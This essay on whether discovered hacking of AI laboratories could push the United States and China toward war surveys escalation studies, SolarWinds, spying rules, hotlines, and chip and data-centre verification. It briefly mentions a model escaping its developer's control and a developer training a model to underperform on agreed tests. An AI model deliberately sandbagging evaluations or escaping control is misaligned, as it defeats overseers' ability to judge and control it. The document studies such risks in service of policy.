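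The crisis has already made officials suspicious, so they may also assume that the rival is hostile and take the intrusion as a sign that missiles will follow.

Emotion could make escalation more or less likely after an intrusion is discovered. The political scientist Rose McDermott argues that fear makes people pessimistic and cautious, while anger makes them optimistic and more willing to take risks. Surprised people are more likely to think the other side acted on purpose.

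The last reason is that some parts of a government know much more about hacking than others. A minister may see an attack in what a specialist would consider a routine intrusion, and may decide how to respond without the specialist present. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, once described fairly minor operations against the Islamic State as "dropping cyberbombs".

An intrusion into an AI laboratory should cause less fear of military disadvantage than one into a military command network. An army that loses its command network could lose a battle within hours, whereas a company that distrusts its training system can pause the run, disconnect the machines and restart from a clean copy. The company might lose weeks of work, but a military strike on the hackers wouldn't recover it. The fear would be stronger if the armed forces depended on the model in combat, or if both governments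 thought that a few weeks would decide the race.

Uneven knowledge could be a bigger problem with an AI laboratory, because the people who find the intruder work for a company. Their account has to pass through executives, lawyers and security agencies before it reaches a president, and may lose its caveats on the way. It may also never get there, and a government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't overreact to it. OpenAI, for example, didn't tell the FBI about its 2023 breach.

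### What American and Chinese documents suggest

No military crisis between the United States and China had tested these ideas, so Buchanan and Cunningham examined what each side had written about cyber operations.

American officials clearly knew about the danger. In 2012 Barack Obama signed a secret directive, later leaked by Edward Snowden, that required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have serious consequences, such as deaths or retaliation against the United States. The requirement covered spying as well as attacks. A general later complained that almost anyone involved in this process could stop an operation.

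In 2018 Donald Trump gave military commanders more freedom. A former deputy head of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, said changes in the law had also let it prepare attacks against a much wider range of rivals. Cyber Command's leaders said they took the risk of escalation seriously and were confident they could manage it.

The Chinese sources were older and less authoritative. The 2013 book from the Academy of Military Science says that an operator can turn surveillance into attack by pressing a key. It also says that every country conducts cyber reconnaissance and that this is unlikely to start a crisis or a war. It doesn't reconcile the two statements.

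Chinese writers paid more attention to other dangers, such as an unauthorised attack by one of their own units or a North Korean attack that drew China into a conflict. Liu Yangyue of China's National University of Defense Technology used the same data as Western sceptics to argue that governments don't always assume the worst when someone hacks them. He worried more about third parties and cited Solar Sunrise as the kind of intrusion that could set off a crisis by mistake.

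Buchanan and Cunningham think it more likely that Chinese officials had overlooked the danger than that they had considered and dismissed it. If so, Beijing might spy carelessly in a crisis and be surprised by Washington's alarm. But the texts fit a less worrying interpretation almost as well, because an army that thinks every country spies on networks has less reason to panic when it catches the United States doing so. The evidence is also getting old, since in 2024 China dissolved the force that had united its military hackers and created a separate Cyberspace Force, whose crisis rules are not public.

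Buchanan and Cunningham concluded only that the risk of escalation "cannot be dismissed". They chose a crisis between the United States and China because escalation seemed most likely there, but acknowledged that even in this case the evidence didn't clearly support the risk. They also thought the evidence was too weak to show that the risk was a myth.

### Hundreds of operations and no war

The sceptics can cite a record of cyber incidents between rival states, which Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness began compiling over a decade ago. They published their first results in 2014, reporting that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011.

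*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019), a Cato Institute paper, uses a larger version of the dataset, with 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. Each operation could involve thousands of separate break-ins. Most of the operations were espionage or limited disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic. Fewer than 15% were attempts to damage or degrade the target's systems.

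The victim retaliated with its own cyber operation within a year in 89 cases, or about a third. Of these responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the others were American operations against Russian and Chinese hackers who had repeatedly broken into American networks. No response scored above six on the dataset's ten-point severity scale, where scores of seven or more imply lasting national damage or deaths. Espionage provoked little retaliation, and this is the most relevant finding here because a government assessing a rival's AI programme would be spying.

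The dataset leaves out operations and retaliation that stayed secret. It also counts only hacking as retaliation, so a victim that imposed sanctions can appear not to have retaliated.

Even a perfect record of restraint over 272 operations doesn't prove that the risk is tiny. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for events that haven't happened yet:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases

If none of the 272 operations led to armed force, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1% per operation. If AI companies discovered ten intrusions by rival states every year, a 1.1% rate would mean about a 10% chance each year that at least one led to force. The real chance is probably much lower, because governments also had good reasons to hold back. But the count alone can't show this, and the estimate assumes that future cases will resemble past ones.

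In 2019, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan offered an explanation for the restraint. According to a summary by the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, they argued that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation. A government that wants to retaliate may not have access to a suitable network when it needs it. If it does, the effects of an attack are uncertain and usually limited, and it may lose the access by using it. Governments will also seldom respond to a cyberattack with military force, because such attacks rarely do enough harm to justify it.

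Most of this argument explains why states don't retaliate by hacking. Only the last point explains why they don't use physical force, and it depends on the harm being small. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Lonergan's later book with the same coauthor, adds that secrecy can give leaders time to calm down, but it makes an exception for intrusions that threaten systems that control nuclear weapons. Governments might come to treat an AI project as a similar exception if they thought it could make nuclear deterrence useless.

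### Surveys and war games

In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about cyber and physical attacks with the same effects. Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) reports that respondents were less willing to support retaliation for the cyberattacks. This suggests that people's reactions depend on the method of attack as well as the harm it does.

That difference has limits. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes a survey by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave in which support for harsher retaliation rose steadily with the severity of a cyberattack and depended less on whether the target was a business or the military. Respondents would therefore probably not have tolerated a devastating attack on an AI company just because it was private.

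Benjamin Jensen and Valeriano surveyed people in the United States, Russia and Israel for the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). They invented two nuclear-armed rivals, Green and Purple, with a territorial dispute and a history of crises. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that a cyber incident had set off the latest crisis, while the others read about a different trigger. Only some could choose cyber responses.

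Of 2,993 respondents, 311 (about 10%) wanted to escalate. The share was highest in Russia, at almost 16%. Americans and Israelis were about as likely to want escalation whether or not the trigger was a cyber operation. Americans who could not choose a cyber response were more likely to recommend a show of military force, so hacking may sometimes replace more dangerous responses. However, the scenario used fictional countries, Green and Purple, and most respondents were not people who would advise a president in a real crisis.

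War games are somewhat closer to real decisions, because players have to argue with one another. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games in which the players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather more intelligence and use diplomacy. In a follow-up survey of 800 people, 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% minor diplomatic or economic measures, and 18% to escalate.

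Schneider also studied war games that American officials played between 2011 and 2016. The players were reluctant to use cyberattacks early in a crisis because cyberattacks seemed too provocative. Later they preferred conventional weapons, which seemed more effective. Lindsay, in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, cites these games as evidence against Buchanan, although the games mostly show when players are willing to launch cyberattacks. A player who thinks hacking is provocative might also be provoked by being hacked.

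Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a later game to test the fear of intrusion more directly. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute. Some teams learned that hackers could exploit a weakness in their own nuclear command system, some had a way into the enemy's system, and others had both or neither.

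The teams that knew about their own weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The teams with a way into the enemy's system were more dangerous, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams also tried to protect themselves in risky ways, by letting lower-ranking officers launch weapons or automating the launch.

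This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, since a nuclear command system is at least as important as a training run. But the game measured nuclear escalation, and a government that holds back its nuclear weapons could still use conventional ones. The game also suggests that the intruder may be more dangerous than the victim. A government with a spy inside a rival's training system might overestimate how easily it could stop the project, and decide to try.

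The most recent experiment is less reassuring. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. They varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was Iran's army, an Iranian-sponsored group or a group with no stated sponsor.

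About 41% of the cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5% after an armed attack. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers defined escalation, because few responses to an armed attack by Iran's army would count as escalating. They checked for this by comparing the cadets' choices with random ones. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54% of cadets escalated, while random choices would have produced 43%. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, while random choices would have produced 29%.

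The cadets mostly wanted to escalate only a little, and many gave deterrence as their reason. Even so, about a third of those who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force. Kreps and Schneider's respondents also distinguished hacking from bombing, but the cadets' answers show that the distinction won't restrain everyone. These answers are limited evidence about espionage, because the attack in the story hurt people, unlike the copying of test results, and because cadets don't decide whether to attack China.

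### A crisis over AI

None of the 272 operations took place during a military crisis between the United States and China, because there had been no such crisis since both countries developed cyber forces. This matters because the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* defines a crisis as a combination of high stakes, a greater chance of war and little time. In a crisis, officials might have four hours to answer an intrusion that they would take four months to answer in a normal year.

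There has since been one partial test of how nuclear powers behave under such tension. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems run by the American company Viasat. The attack spread beyond Ukraine and cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. It did actual damage in NATO countries at the most dangerous moment in Europe for decades. Western governments publicly blamed Russia in May and didn't use force. But they were trying hard to avoid war with Russia, which probably explains their restraint.

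China's past restraint may have a similar explanation. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that China would have faced a much stronger American military in any earlier crisis, and that this advantage was shrinking. Healey and Singh (2025) argue more generally in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* that cyber conflict has steadily intensified without leading to war, but that the major cyber powers also rarely fought each other for any reason after the Cold War. If great-power wars become more likely, that record will be a less reliable guide to whether cyber conflict escalates.

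Official attitudes may change too. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defence institute RUSI, recommended quicker, broader and proportionate responses to intrusions that fall short of force. But a quick response leaves investigators less time to find out what the intruder wanted.

Most past operations also did little damage, so sceptics may be generalising from cases that gave the victim little reason to escalate. Iran's response to Stuxnet is a better test, because the United States and Israel had physically damaged a nuclear programme that Iran's leaders considered vital. Iran did not respond with missiles, but American officials blamed it for wiping tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco in 2012 and for flooding the websites of American banks with traffic. Iran was much weaker than the United States, so it is again hard to say whether the nature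 of the attack or the balance of power restrained it.

A government might value an AI project even more than Iran valued its centrifuges. If its leaders believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others permanently, they might accept a serious risk of war to protect their lead. Lindsay argues, however, that high stakes can encourage concessions. A government that discovers a rival deep inside its networks may realise it would do badly in a war, and decide to bargain. In an AI race, it might slow its project or agree to inspections. It would be much less likely to do so if it thought its rival was about to pull far ahead.

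Force is a poor way to remove an intruder, even from a project the government values highly. Bombing the hackers' offices would not delete code they had already installed, and would invite an attack on the data centre the government wanted to protect. The company can usually remove the intruder and continue. Governments also have long experience of catching foreign spies and know roughly how the other side expects them to respond. interface's *Cyber Red Flags* notes that states grudgingly accept espionage for national security.

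The closest any state has come to answering hackers with bombs was in May 2019, when Israel said it had stopped a Hamas cyberattack and then destroyed the building where the hackers worked. Hamas was already firing rockets at Israel and Israel was already bombing Gaza, so adding the hackers to its targets was a small escalation. The case suggests that a discovered intrusion would be most dangerous if the United States and China were already fighting over something else.

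### SolarWinds

In December 2020 the American security company FireEye found that someone had stolen its hacking tools. Its investigators traced the theft to Orion, a program that many organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers had broken into SolarWinds, the company that makes Orion, and hidden a backdoor in Orion's software updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised updates. The hackers then broke into nine US government agencies and about 100 companies. They reached the business networks of the agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads and viewed source code at Microsoft.

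Some politicians reacted as Buchanan's argument would predict. Senator Dick Durbin called the operation "virtually a declaration of war". Senator Mitt Romney compared it to Russian bombers flying over the country undetected.

The government's own response was slower and calmer. It ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion on the day the compromise became public. Three weeks later the FBI and other agencies said that the hackers were probably Russian and seemed to be gathering intelligence. On 15 April 2021 Joe Biden formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds hack. He expelled ten Russian diplomats, imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies and restricted American banks' purchases of Russian government debt. These measures were also a response to Russia's interference in the 2020 election.

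The White House said the intrusion had let Russia spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. Officials therefore understood that the same access could be used for sabotage, and still chose sanctions. Biden said he could have gone further but did not want to start "a cycle of escalation and conflict". Russia expelled ten American diplomats in return. In June, Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva and agreed to begin talks on cybersecurity.

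One reason for the restraint is that American agencies also spy on a large scale, so the US can't easily claim that spying is an act of war. In 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", referring to the theft of about 22 million people's personnel files from the US government by Chinese hackers.

SolarWinds is good evidence of how a government reacts to a discovered intrusion in an ordinary year, but much weaker evidence of how it would react in a crisis. The case resembles an intrusion into an AI laboratory in that the hackers entered through a supplier, stayed for months, and read valuable material at private companies without destroying anything. But the United States and Russia were not in a military crisis, and investigators had time to look for signs of sabotage. Officials might have reacted differently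 if they had found the same code during a blockade of Taiwan, in a data centre where a training run had just failed.

### Force and slower harms

There is much stronger evidence that discovered spying causes slower harms than that it escalates to force. Governments that discover spying regularly expel diplomats, charge hackers and impose sanctions. The United States expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions after SolarWinds. It also prosecuted Linwei Ding for stealing from Google and later imposed sanctions on his Chinese company, without proof that China's government had ordered the theft. These measures do damage, but both sides understand them and can usually stop there.

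Discovered spying can also end talks. The U-2 crisis ruined the Paris summit in 1960. In 2014 the United States and China were beginning to discuss military cyber operations, and the American defence secretary had briefed Chinese officials on US strategy. Then the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with stealing from American companies. Buchanan and Cunningham say the charges derailed the effort, and six years later they knew of no official dialogue that had replaced it. The talks ended because prosecutors made the spying public, which suggests that a government's response can do as much diplomatic damage as the intrusion.

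Discovered spying doesn't always end talks, however, and leaders who want an agreement can apparently overlook a good deal of it. In 2015, after Washington prepared sanctions over Chinese hacking, Obama and Xi agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting data from American models, but the two governments still held their first AI talks in two years that month. Trump and Xi met in November despite reports of a Pentagon sabotage office and of a suspected Chinese spy close to Nvidia's chief executive.

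A company that discovers an intrusion will almost certainly tighten secrecy, because that is the obvious response. AI companies have already closed off rooms and restricted what employees can see. They would do some of this even without foreign spies, since they also want to keep secrets from competitors, but each discovered intrusion gives their security teams a stronger case for further restrictions.

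The evidence that discovered spying makes states race faster is weaker. Iran had roughly twice as many centrifuges installed in 2013 as in 2010, the year Stuxnet became public, but it was expanding its programme anyway, and Stuxnet was sabotage rather than spying. China has tried harder to replace American technology since Snowden revealed how extensively the United States spied on it, but American limits on chip exports have probably given it a much stronger reason to do so. A laboratory that learns a rival has read its plans might hurry to finish before the rival can use them, or it might lose months rebuilding its network.

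These slower harms could still make a later crisis more dangerous. If the United States and China stop talking and hide their AI programmes more thoroughly, each will know less about the other and have more reason to spy. When one of them next finds an intruder, its officials will have fewer people on the other side to ask about it.

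## Ways to lower the risk

A government that spies on AI laboratories can make a dangerous misunderstanding less likely by keeping its hackers out of the systems where an intrusion would cause the most alarm. It can do this without its rival's cooperation. A laboratory can also make sabotage less damaging, so that its government has less to fear from an intruder. The other remedies need both governments to agree and have a mixed record.

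### Restraint by the spying government

The spying government could forbid its agencies to enter any system that runs training, and require a minister's approval for intrusions close to one. It could also prefer sources that can't cause damage, such as someone in a company's policy team who passes on test results, to a hacker whose administrator password would let him corrupt a training run. Test results are mostly in email and shared folders, so a government that only wants to assess its rival would lose fairly little apart from the logs that show when a run will finish. A government that wanted to be able to carry out MAIM's threats couldn't accept a ban on entering training systems.

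Barack Obama's 2012 directive, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* (PPD-20), could serve as a model because it required presidential approval for risky spying as well as risky attacks. The risks included "significant responsive actions against the United States", so officials had to consider how the victim might react as well as what the operation would do. Reading a rival's training logs damages nothing, but it might have needed Obama's approval because the rival might retaliate if it found out.

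The rule let the head of the agency that wanted to conduct the operation decide whether the risk was high enough to involve the president. An agency confident that nobody would catch its hackers could decide that it wasn't. A rule for AI laboratories would be harder to evade if it listed the systems that hackers may not enter without permission.

Outsiders can't tell how well PPD-20 worked. Donald Trump rescinded it in 2018, according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*, and delegated more authority to the defence secretary. In August 2026 he also let federal law enforcement use hacking tools against foreign criminal groups, with help from private companies (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). The companies need written government approval,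 as the legal note *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* explains, and their targets are criminals rather than states. But criminals often work through other people's computers, so a Chinese company might one day find an American contractor in its network who was only pursuing a criminal.

It is hard to reassure a rival with restraint it can't see. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* describes how the White House published a summary of PPD-20 that promised "the least action necessary" and left out offensive operations. The leaked full text ordered agencies to identify foreign targets and maintain the ability to attack them. Chinese readers learned about the directive's approval rule and the search for targets from the same document, so they had little reason to find the rule more convincing than the search. Buchanan and Cunningham suggest that the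 US military explain how it manages the risk of escalation. That might teach other armed forces something, but it wouldn't prove that American hackers follow the rules.

Restraint helps even if nobody knows about it, because the laboratory finds fewer intruders to be alarmed by. Announcing the restraint carries a risk, because any intruder the laboratory still finds will look more like a saboteur. The earlier calculation assumed that 50% of spies and 60% of saboteurs would map a laboratory's training system, so finding an intruder there revealed little about the intruder's purpose. Suppose a new rule cuts the spies' share to 5%. The laboratory will find only a tenth as many spies in that system. But if its government knows about the rule and believes spies follow it, it will conclude that a saboteur is 12 times as likely as a spy to map the system. In a quiet period, its estimate of the chance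 that such an intruder is a saboteur will rise from about 6% to about 39%, well above the 20% that justified a forceful response.

On these invented numbers, a government that announces the rule has to enforce it strictly, because one careless hacker will look like a saboteur. The rule helps more in a crisis, when the target would respond forcefully to any intruder in its training system even without the rule. With a tenth as many spies there, the target would make far fewer mistaken responses.

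Buchanan and Cunningham report that Chinese scholars have endorsed a mutual promise to stay out of systems that control nuclear weapons. Two governments could extend that promise to the systems that train AI models, but it would be harder to keep because those systems hold highly valuable commercial secrets, while there is no money to be made from breaking into nuclear command systems.

Buchanan warned that some of the old remedies for the security dilemma would not work in networks. Hilary Hurd, who reviewed his book for the Modern War Institute (2017), lists stronger basic defences, better communication in a crisis and support for strong encryption among his proposals. Support for encryption has the advantage of being visible to other countries. A government that lets everyone use encryption it can't break gives up some of its ability to spy, and foreign experts can check the mathematics.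 Hurd doubted that the United States would limit itself in this way, and Trump's decision to rescind PPD-20 the next year fits that prediction.

### Defences, backups and patience

Buchanan argued that many famous intrusions succeeded because of poor management rather than brilliant hacking. When Chinese hackers stole the US government's personnel files in 2015, for example, the agency that held them was using outdated systems and did not require a second proof of identity at login. Basic defences keep out teenagers and petty criminals, so fewer intruders can be mistaken for a rival state.

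A laboratory can also limit the damage from sabotage by keeping clean copies of its model and data on machines that an intruder can't reach. This gives its government a reason to wait. In the earlier calculation, the threshold for a forceful response was a 20% chance of sabotage, because the response meant a loss of 20 units and sabotage a loss of 100. If good backups reduce the loss from sabotage to 30, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 30, or about 67%. The government in the crisis, which put the chance at 44%, should now wait.

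Waiting is useful only if investigators can learn something in the meantime, so the laboratory has to store its activity logs where an intruder can't edit them. The laboratory's government could decide in advance which questions investigators must answer before it considers force, such as whether the intruder touched the backups. Agreeing on those questions would be much harder just after the intrusion was discovered.

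An investigation can add to the danger. Hurd points out that a government often has to hack other networks to learn who attacked it, and asks how else Washington could have known that North Korea attacked Sony. A careful victim might therefore break into the suspected government's networks during a crisis to make sure it was blaming the right country.

### Security makes a rival harder to read

Better security also keeps out spies whose reports might have reassured a rival, and military planners tend to prepare for the worst when they are unsure.

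The United States and Russia now face this problem with nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, and inspections had stopped years before. Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the treaty negotiations, expects intelligence estimates of Russian forces to widen from a narrow figure to a range of possibilities. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) that commanders will then "probably ask for more stuff".

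The same could happen with AI. Suppose Washington thinks the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one, and has sources good enough to be confident of that estimate to within two months. At worst, America is four months ahead. If Chinese companies improve their security and Washington loses those sources, the margin of error might grow to nine months. At worst, China is then three months ahead, although nothing about its models has changed. American officials who planned for that case would tell their laboratories to hurry.

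Laboratories should still be hard to break into, because a flaw that lets in a spy whose findings would reassure a rival also lets in thieves, saboteurs and criminals. A company could protect its weights and training systems at the highest level on RAND's scale and still show a rival government some of its test results. The rival would need a way to check the results, or it would suspect that the company had picked them to mislead. So a government that plans to make its laboratories much more secure should ideally offer its rival some verified information at the same time.

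### Protecting satellites by treaty

Two arms agreements from 1972 offer a precedent for rivals agreeing to be watched. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) on offensive missiles, signed the same day, has the same rules.

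Neither country had to change its existing construction practices, so the Soviet Union could keep the roofs on its existing factories. But a new cover to hide a missile could violate the agreement, and the American delegation specifically mentioned submarines in port. The two sides also set up a commission to discuss suspicious events privately, including accidental interference with a satellite.

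The rules protected only monitoring consistent with international law, so they did not cover a U-2 over Soviet territory or a human spy. They outlasted the treaties that introduced them. The United States left the anti-missile treaty in 2002, but Washington and Moscow kept a similar promise in New START until it expired. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that analysts who see interference with an early-warning satellite could now suspect that an attack has begun.

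The United States and China could adopt the same rule for data centres, promising not to blind the satellites that watch large sites, hide cooling equipment under new roofs or move the machines underground. This would cost little and wouldn't give foreign inspectors access to anyone's model. But it would protect only the method of monitoring that reveals least about AI, and no government is likely to promise not to interfere with foreign hackers.

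### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

Washington and Beijing have tried once to limit cyber espionage against each other. In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). The United States wanted to keep spying for other purposes, and The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) notes that limiting the pledge to commercial theft exempts a wide range of espionage. The pledge covers stealing a model's weights for a Chinese company, but not stealing its test results for an intelligence agency or, arguably, stealing the weights for an army.

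Chinese intrusions did fall sharply. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, counts 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations, by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. According to an article in Lawfare, FireEye's chart shows a drop from 60 or 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 to fewer than ten from the autumn of 2015.

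The pledge can't explain most of that drop, because the drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye gives several other causes. Xi was reorganising the army's hackers and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. FireEye and others had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and in May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* presents the case that those charges caused much of the drop. The threat of sanctions may also have led China both to sign the pledge and to reduce its hacking.

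Still, the pledge may have had some effect of its own. A later article in Lawfare reports that FireEye saw a dramatic decrease in Chinese hacking of Western genetic research after September 2015, although Beijing still considered the field a priority. But FireEye could count only the hacking it detected, mostly in its customers' networks, so its count would also have fallen if some hackers had become better at hiding.

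People also disagree about how long China kept its promise. In July 2018 James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that most people thought it was holding, according to Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*. The US Trade Representative had already accused China of breaking it. ASPI's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), which the Australian institute produced with American and German colleagues, concluded that September that China wasn't keeping its commitments. Two months later, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement (The Hill's *NSA official*). He also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since it was made, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

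One reason for the disagreement is that the pledge bans spying for a particular purpose, and outsiders usually can't see the purpose. FireEye found groups collecting files on navigation technology but couldn't tell whether the files were for companies or the armed forces. Almost everything in an AI laboratory has both commercial and military uses. An agreement about AI would be easier to check if it banned hacking into particular systems, such as those used for training, for any purpose. Security companies could then count the intrusions they found without having to guess the motive.

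### Hotlines

As of 2020, the United States had three channels for discussing cyber incidents with Russia, according to Buchanan and Cunningham: a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin, a link between the centres that exchange nuclear notifications, and a link between technical teams. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centres to warn Moscow against interfering with the American election. The message arrived, but it is hard to show that it changed what Russia did.

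The United States and China had only a general defence hotline, set up in 2008, and a line for cybercrime and law enforcement that grew out of the 2015 agreement. Neither government appears to have announced a dedicated line for military cyber crises since, so a call about an intruder would probably be between senior officials who know little about hacking, and they might not speak at all. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

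The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 might help, but it's unclear whether it covers spying. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal as a way to give notice of AI incidents that threaten national security. A model's escape from its developer's control would clearly qualify, but a foreign hacker's break-in to a training system might not, unless the hacker was an AI agent.

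Even a good hotline won't let a laboratory's government determine whether an intruder is a spy or a saboteur. The government that sent the hackers has nothing to lose by denying it, and probably will. The call also alerts the hackers, who may then destroy evidence. But it gives the guilty government a chance to withdraw them quietly. If a third country or a criminal was responsible, an innocent government could offer evidence to support its denial. In the 2015 agreement, both sides promised to answer requests about malicious activity from their territory and to report what they found. Officials are more likely to do this for people they already know, so regular use in quiet times probably matters more than the equipment. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two governments to develop "a habit of talking".

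### Inspecting data centres

Governments would have less reason to spy if they could learn some of what they want by agreement. The most familiar method is to send inspectors, who could count the chips in a declared data centre, measure its power supply and compare both with what the owner reported.

New START shows how detailed inspection rules have to be. Before the pandemic, the United States and Russia could each make 18 visits a year, and negotiators had even agreed that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". A treaty on AI would need to be stricter about what inspectors carry, because a terabyte of model weights fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

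An inspection that only counts chips keeps the model secret, but it doesn't show what the chips are doing and covers only declared sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes that countries verify each other's nuclear weapons without on-site inspectors, by exchanging data and exposing their missiles and bombers for the other's satellites to count. Countries could do something similar with large data centres by declaring their size and power use and leaving cooling equipment in view. This would give a rough idea of how much computing power a country has without giving anyone access to a building.

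### Checks on chips

The time a chip takes to reply to a message can help to prove where it is. A computer at a known location sends a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. This could reveal that someone has moved chips to another country, but not what the chips are computing. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that could help customers locate their chips, but a state that wanted to hide chips would not install it.

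Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious check in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, a short code computed from its weights that doesn't reveal them. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for records of the training that produced them. The inspectors could then rerun a small part of the training to see whether the records were accurate.

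Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a hidden training run and the inspectors examined *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of them would be:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips, such as 1,000 out of 100,000, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of discovering it. This assumes that the inspectors know about all the chips and that nobody has tampered with the records inside them.

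China would also have to trust the device that did the checking. Chinese regulators already suspect American chips of containing hidden functions, and an American system for monitoring those chips would look like proof. Engineers from both countries would have to be able to examine the design.

### Shared testing

The two governments could also agree on a set of tests and watch each other's developers run them on unreleased models. The developers would keep the models on their own machines and share only the scores. Allies have gone further. In late 2024, American and British government testers jointly examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

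Rivals have also exchanged test data. When the Soviet Union tested a missile, the missile radioed measurements of its performance to the ground, and American listening stations intercepted the signals. Soviet engineers began encrypting more of them in the 1970s, and the two governments argued about it for years. In the START treaty of 1991, they banned most such encryption and agreed to give each other recordings of the data, because both preferred revealing how well their own missiles worked to guessing about the other's.

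Test scores for AI models are less trustworthy than missile data, because a developer might train a model to do badly on purpose or submit its second-best one. A fingerprint of the tested model's weights would at least let inspectors check later whether the company went on to use the same model. A government may also not want to share its tests for dangerous cyber capabilities with a rival, since the questions would reveal which weaknesses it knows about.

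### Late 2026, and what would still take a spy

In late 2026, the two governments were not close to adopting any of these proposals, although they planned to exchange advice on testing. Prominent people in the technology industry had been calling for stricter regulation for weeks before the September summit, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Domestic regulation could force companies to keep better records, which inspectors might eventually use, but it wouldn't by itself give either government access to the other country's laboratories.

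Even if both governments accepted every proposal, some facts would remain out of reach.

| What a government wants to know | What agreed access could show | What would still take a spy |
|---|---|---|
| How capable the best unreleased model is | Scores for the model that the developer presents | Whether the developer has a better one |
| What a rival is training now | The scale of training at declared sites | Undeclared sites, and what the developer hopes to achieve |
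| Which research methods it uses | Very little, because companies would refuse | Almost all of them |
| How well it tests and controls its systems | Written procedures and some test results | Problems that managers hide from inspectors |
| What its leaders intend | What they choose to say | Private plans, if they have any |

Inspectors would be best able to answer the first two questions, which matter most to a government that fears a rival is about to pull far ahead. They would learn least about research methods, but a government that only wants to know whether it is in danger can do without most of those and wants them much less than a thief does.

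Agreed access would therefore leave spies with a narrower job, mainly looking for cheating and trying to learn what leaders really plan. Neither task requires them to enter a training system. A hidden data centre needs builders, electricity and a supply of chips, and a hidden model needs staff who know about it. A government could look for these from outside the laboratory's network or through a human source.
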